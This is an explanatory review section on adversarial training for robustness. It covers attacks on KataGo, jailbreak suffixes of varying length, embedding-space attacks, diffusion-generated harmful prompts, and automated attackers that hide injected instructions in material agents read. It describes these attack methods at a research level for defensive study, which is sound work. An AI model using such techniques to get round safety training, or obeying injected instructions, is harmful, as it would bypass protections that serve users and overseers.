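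The attacker still had the advantage at any fixed model size. On the spam task, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation needed for a 2% attack success rate. Larger models took relatively more computation to attack, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage by increasing model size as well as training. This extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. The attacker's and defender's computation are also not directly comparable, because a defender trains the model once, while these attacks started afresh on each text.

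Adversarial training protected models less as the test attack differed more from the training attack. Models trained against attacks that added strings to the end of a text also resisted a weaker attack that added them in the same place. When the string appeared nine-tenths of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, but smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the start, no model reliably resisted the attack.

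### Go programs and new opponents

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so an attack can't succeed merely by making the correct answer ambiguous, as it sometimes can with images. The input is a board position, which the attacker influences through legal moves.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The opponent exploited a weakness involving cyclic groups of stones, and could win even when KataGo's search visited positions 10 million times per move. A human expert learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

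KataGo's developers then added positions with the weakness to its self-play training. As players found new variants, the share of training games that started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the new versions defended well against the original opponent, but an opponent that resumed training against one of them won 47% of its games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move.

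KataGo's May 2024 version had received more than twice as much adversarial training, but still lost 56% of its games to another new opponent at 65,536 visits per move. Robustness to one opponent did not carry over to opponents trained later, even though the new attacks still used cyclic groups. KataGo did not necessarily become weaker, since the two percentages come from games with different opponents and different amounts of search.

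### From short attacks to longer ones

Robustness transfers more predictably to new attacks that differ from the training attacks only in length. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse, add a string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a request. Longer strings are more effective but take longer to generate. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose that training on strings of length proportional to √M is enough to resist strings of length M.

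Their theory concerns a much simpler task. A one-layer linear transformer reads N solved examples of a regression problem with d-dimensional inputs and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds m altered examples in training and M at test time. If neither number is much larger than N, and the attacker may alter each example by an amount of order √d, the expected squared error under attack is at most of order

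d + d²/N + N² (√M / m)⁴.

If M becomes four times as large, doubling m keeps the last term unchanged. However, the formula is only a loose upper bound on the error. A model that always predicts zero has an expected error of half the trace of the input covariance matrix, whatever the attacker does. The exact bound behind the formula is always at least four times that error, so it cannot show that the trained model does better than always predicting zero. The dependence on √M/m is a hypothesis that needs to be tested in experiments.

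Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on adversarial strings of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 5 to 120 tokens. When the same method generated the training and test strings, attack success rose with √M/m for every model, where M is the length of the test strings and m is the length of the training strings, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

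The relationship often disappeared for other attack methods. For Llama 3, the correlation was 0.26 for one unseen method and zero for another. Two more methods almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain. Longer training strings also did not consistently help against an attack that rewrites the whole request. Against Vicuna, this attack succeeded 84% of the time without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token strings, and 55% after training on 50-token strings.

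Searching for token strings is slow because gradient steps don't apply directly to discrete symbols. Many methods therefore perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why this should protect against attacks made of real tokens. For a similar linear transformer, they prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs, and the bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows.

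The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. The bound is small when none of these values is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on their variance, which improved the tradeoff between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models and six attacks. These results support the penalty, but the theory only partly explains them, because lowering an upper bound on the error does not prove that the error itself falls.

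### Closing the distribution gap

A model trained against elaborate attacks may still comply when someone rephrases or translates a harmful request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the training set. Standard methods search hard for the worst perturbation around each training prompt, but the prompts cover little of what people might write. The uncovered prompts are, in effect, the blind spots described earlier for image data.

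The distribution they want to cover consists of pairs of a prompt x and a harmful response y, with the frequencies they have in natural language. A standard language model predicts y from x, but here the problem is to find prompts that could lead to a given y. Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses and can therefore fill in either part. Their method, distributional adversarial training, works as follows:

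1. Take a harmful response from an existing dataset.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts for it from the diffusion model.
3. Keep the 16 that most effectively draw harmful answers from the model under training. With 100 harmful behaviours, this gives 1,600 prompts.
4. Train the model to refuse these prompts while an attack perturbs their embeddings. A penalty keeps its answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

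A theorem relates the loss on generated prompts to the loss on real ones. Suppose that the loss under the worst perturbation always lies between −K and K. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set. Let D be this distance between the real prompts for a response and the generated ones, averaged over harmful responses. Then

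|average loss on real prompts − average loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2KD.

The proof is short:

1. Both averages use the same distribution of responses, so they differ only in the prompts drawn for each response.
2. For a single response, one can turn the real prompt distribution into the generated one by moving an amount of probability equal to their total variation distance. The loss changes by at most 2K wherever probability moves.
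3. Averaging over responses gives 2KD.

The bound is informative only if D is well below 1, since two losses between −K and K differ by at most 2K. Nobody knows D for natural language. The theorem also does not account for the error from training on a finite sample, and the filtering in step 3 changes the distribution. If few prompts tie for the top score, the selected prompts come from a region with only about 1.6% of the diffusion model's probability. Their distribution is then about 0.98 away from the model's own, so even a perfect diffusion model would not give a useful guarantee.

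The experiments are therefore the main evidence. The table shows how often attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded across 100 harmful requests, and how often the model complied with requests on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Training | Diffusion attack | Any of five attacks | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding attacks on a fixed set of prompts | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
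| MixAT, which combines token and embedding attacks | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts without embedding attacks | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Training on generated prompts alone protected the model against the diffusion attack but not against a different one, and training on embedding attacks alone did the reverse. On Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, the full method combining both reduced the success rate of the five attacks combined to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT.

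Most of the advantage over earlier methods is on the diffusion attack, which samples prompts the same way the training method does. In the other four attacks on Llama 3, the highest success rate was 8% after distributional adversarial training and 13% after training with embedding attacks on fixed prompts. The results show that the protection extends to new harmful requests, but they are weaker evidence about attacks from a different source.

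Hu and colleagues also varied the number of generated prompts per behaviour. As this number rose from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed at about 40%. The main experiment also used 16 prompts, but the same attack succeeded 32% of the time. Its model complied more often on XSTest, which may explain part of the difference. Sampling error may also contribute, since each success rate comes from 100 requests and has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The fall from 54% to 22% is much larger than this error.

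The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. At equal compliance, training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour made the model robust to 39% of diffusion attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, more than the 16 least effective prompts did. Importance sampling explains this better than the theorem does, because the gain comes from oversampling failures rather than matching the natural distribution.

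### Training agents against prompt injection

Language models increasingly act as agents that read email, search the web and run programs. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The agent could stop the attack by refusing the whole task, but to be useful it has to ignore the hidden instructions and finish the task.

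OpenAI has trained its production models against such attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learned by self-play against several defending models. The attacker was rewarded for each valid attack that succeeded, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their tasks. Training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the developers used many defenders with different weaknesses.

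They then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, keeping the strongest half of the attacks for testing, along with some datasets and the whole field of agentic coding. The results depended on the test:

- On the held-out attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- When GPT-Red made new attacks in a held-out red-teaming exercise, fewer than 4% succeeded.
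- On a collection of attacks written by people in 2025, none succeeded after the developers corrected one grading error.

The first result is the most cautious because it includes attacks selected for their strength, though grading errors in some tests prevent any model from scoring 100%. The second used the same attacker model that had supplied the training attacks. The third used a fixed collection of attacks from before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not have been tailored to that model. In a separate controlled experiment, defenders became more robust when the attacker trained alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

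An attacker that succeeds more often does not always provide better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 training tasks. Against the agent model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of the tasks and PISmith on 69%. The study then trained agents on each attacker's successful attacks and tested them on 40 other tasks with three new attacks. The table gives the success rate of the most effective new attack.

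| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer attacks | Trained on PISmith attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation of correct actions | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and in the other rows the gap is one or two tasks out of 40. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger training attacker doesn't guarantee a more robust agent, but not that it usually produces a weaker one.

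Adversarial training also lowered the share of tasks the models completed when they were not under attack. Qwen3-4B completed 62% before training and between 49% and 61% afterwards, while Llama-8B fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%.

He and colleagues attribute the weak relationship between attack success and robustness to poor coverage. Both attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept rewording a few strategies, so thousands of successful attacks could teach the agent to resist only a few kinds of attack. To test this, the researchers had a language model rate how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after early training.

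Their own attacker earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a strategy that its earlier ones don't explain, and it reached a score of about 0.6. After three agents trained on its attacks, attackers that adapted to them succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time, and the agents completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before. The method also changes how the agent learns, by giving feedback on individual tokens as well as on the outcome of the whole task, so better coverage may account for only part of the gain.
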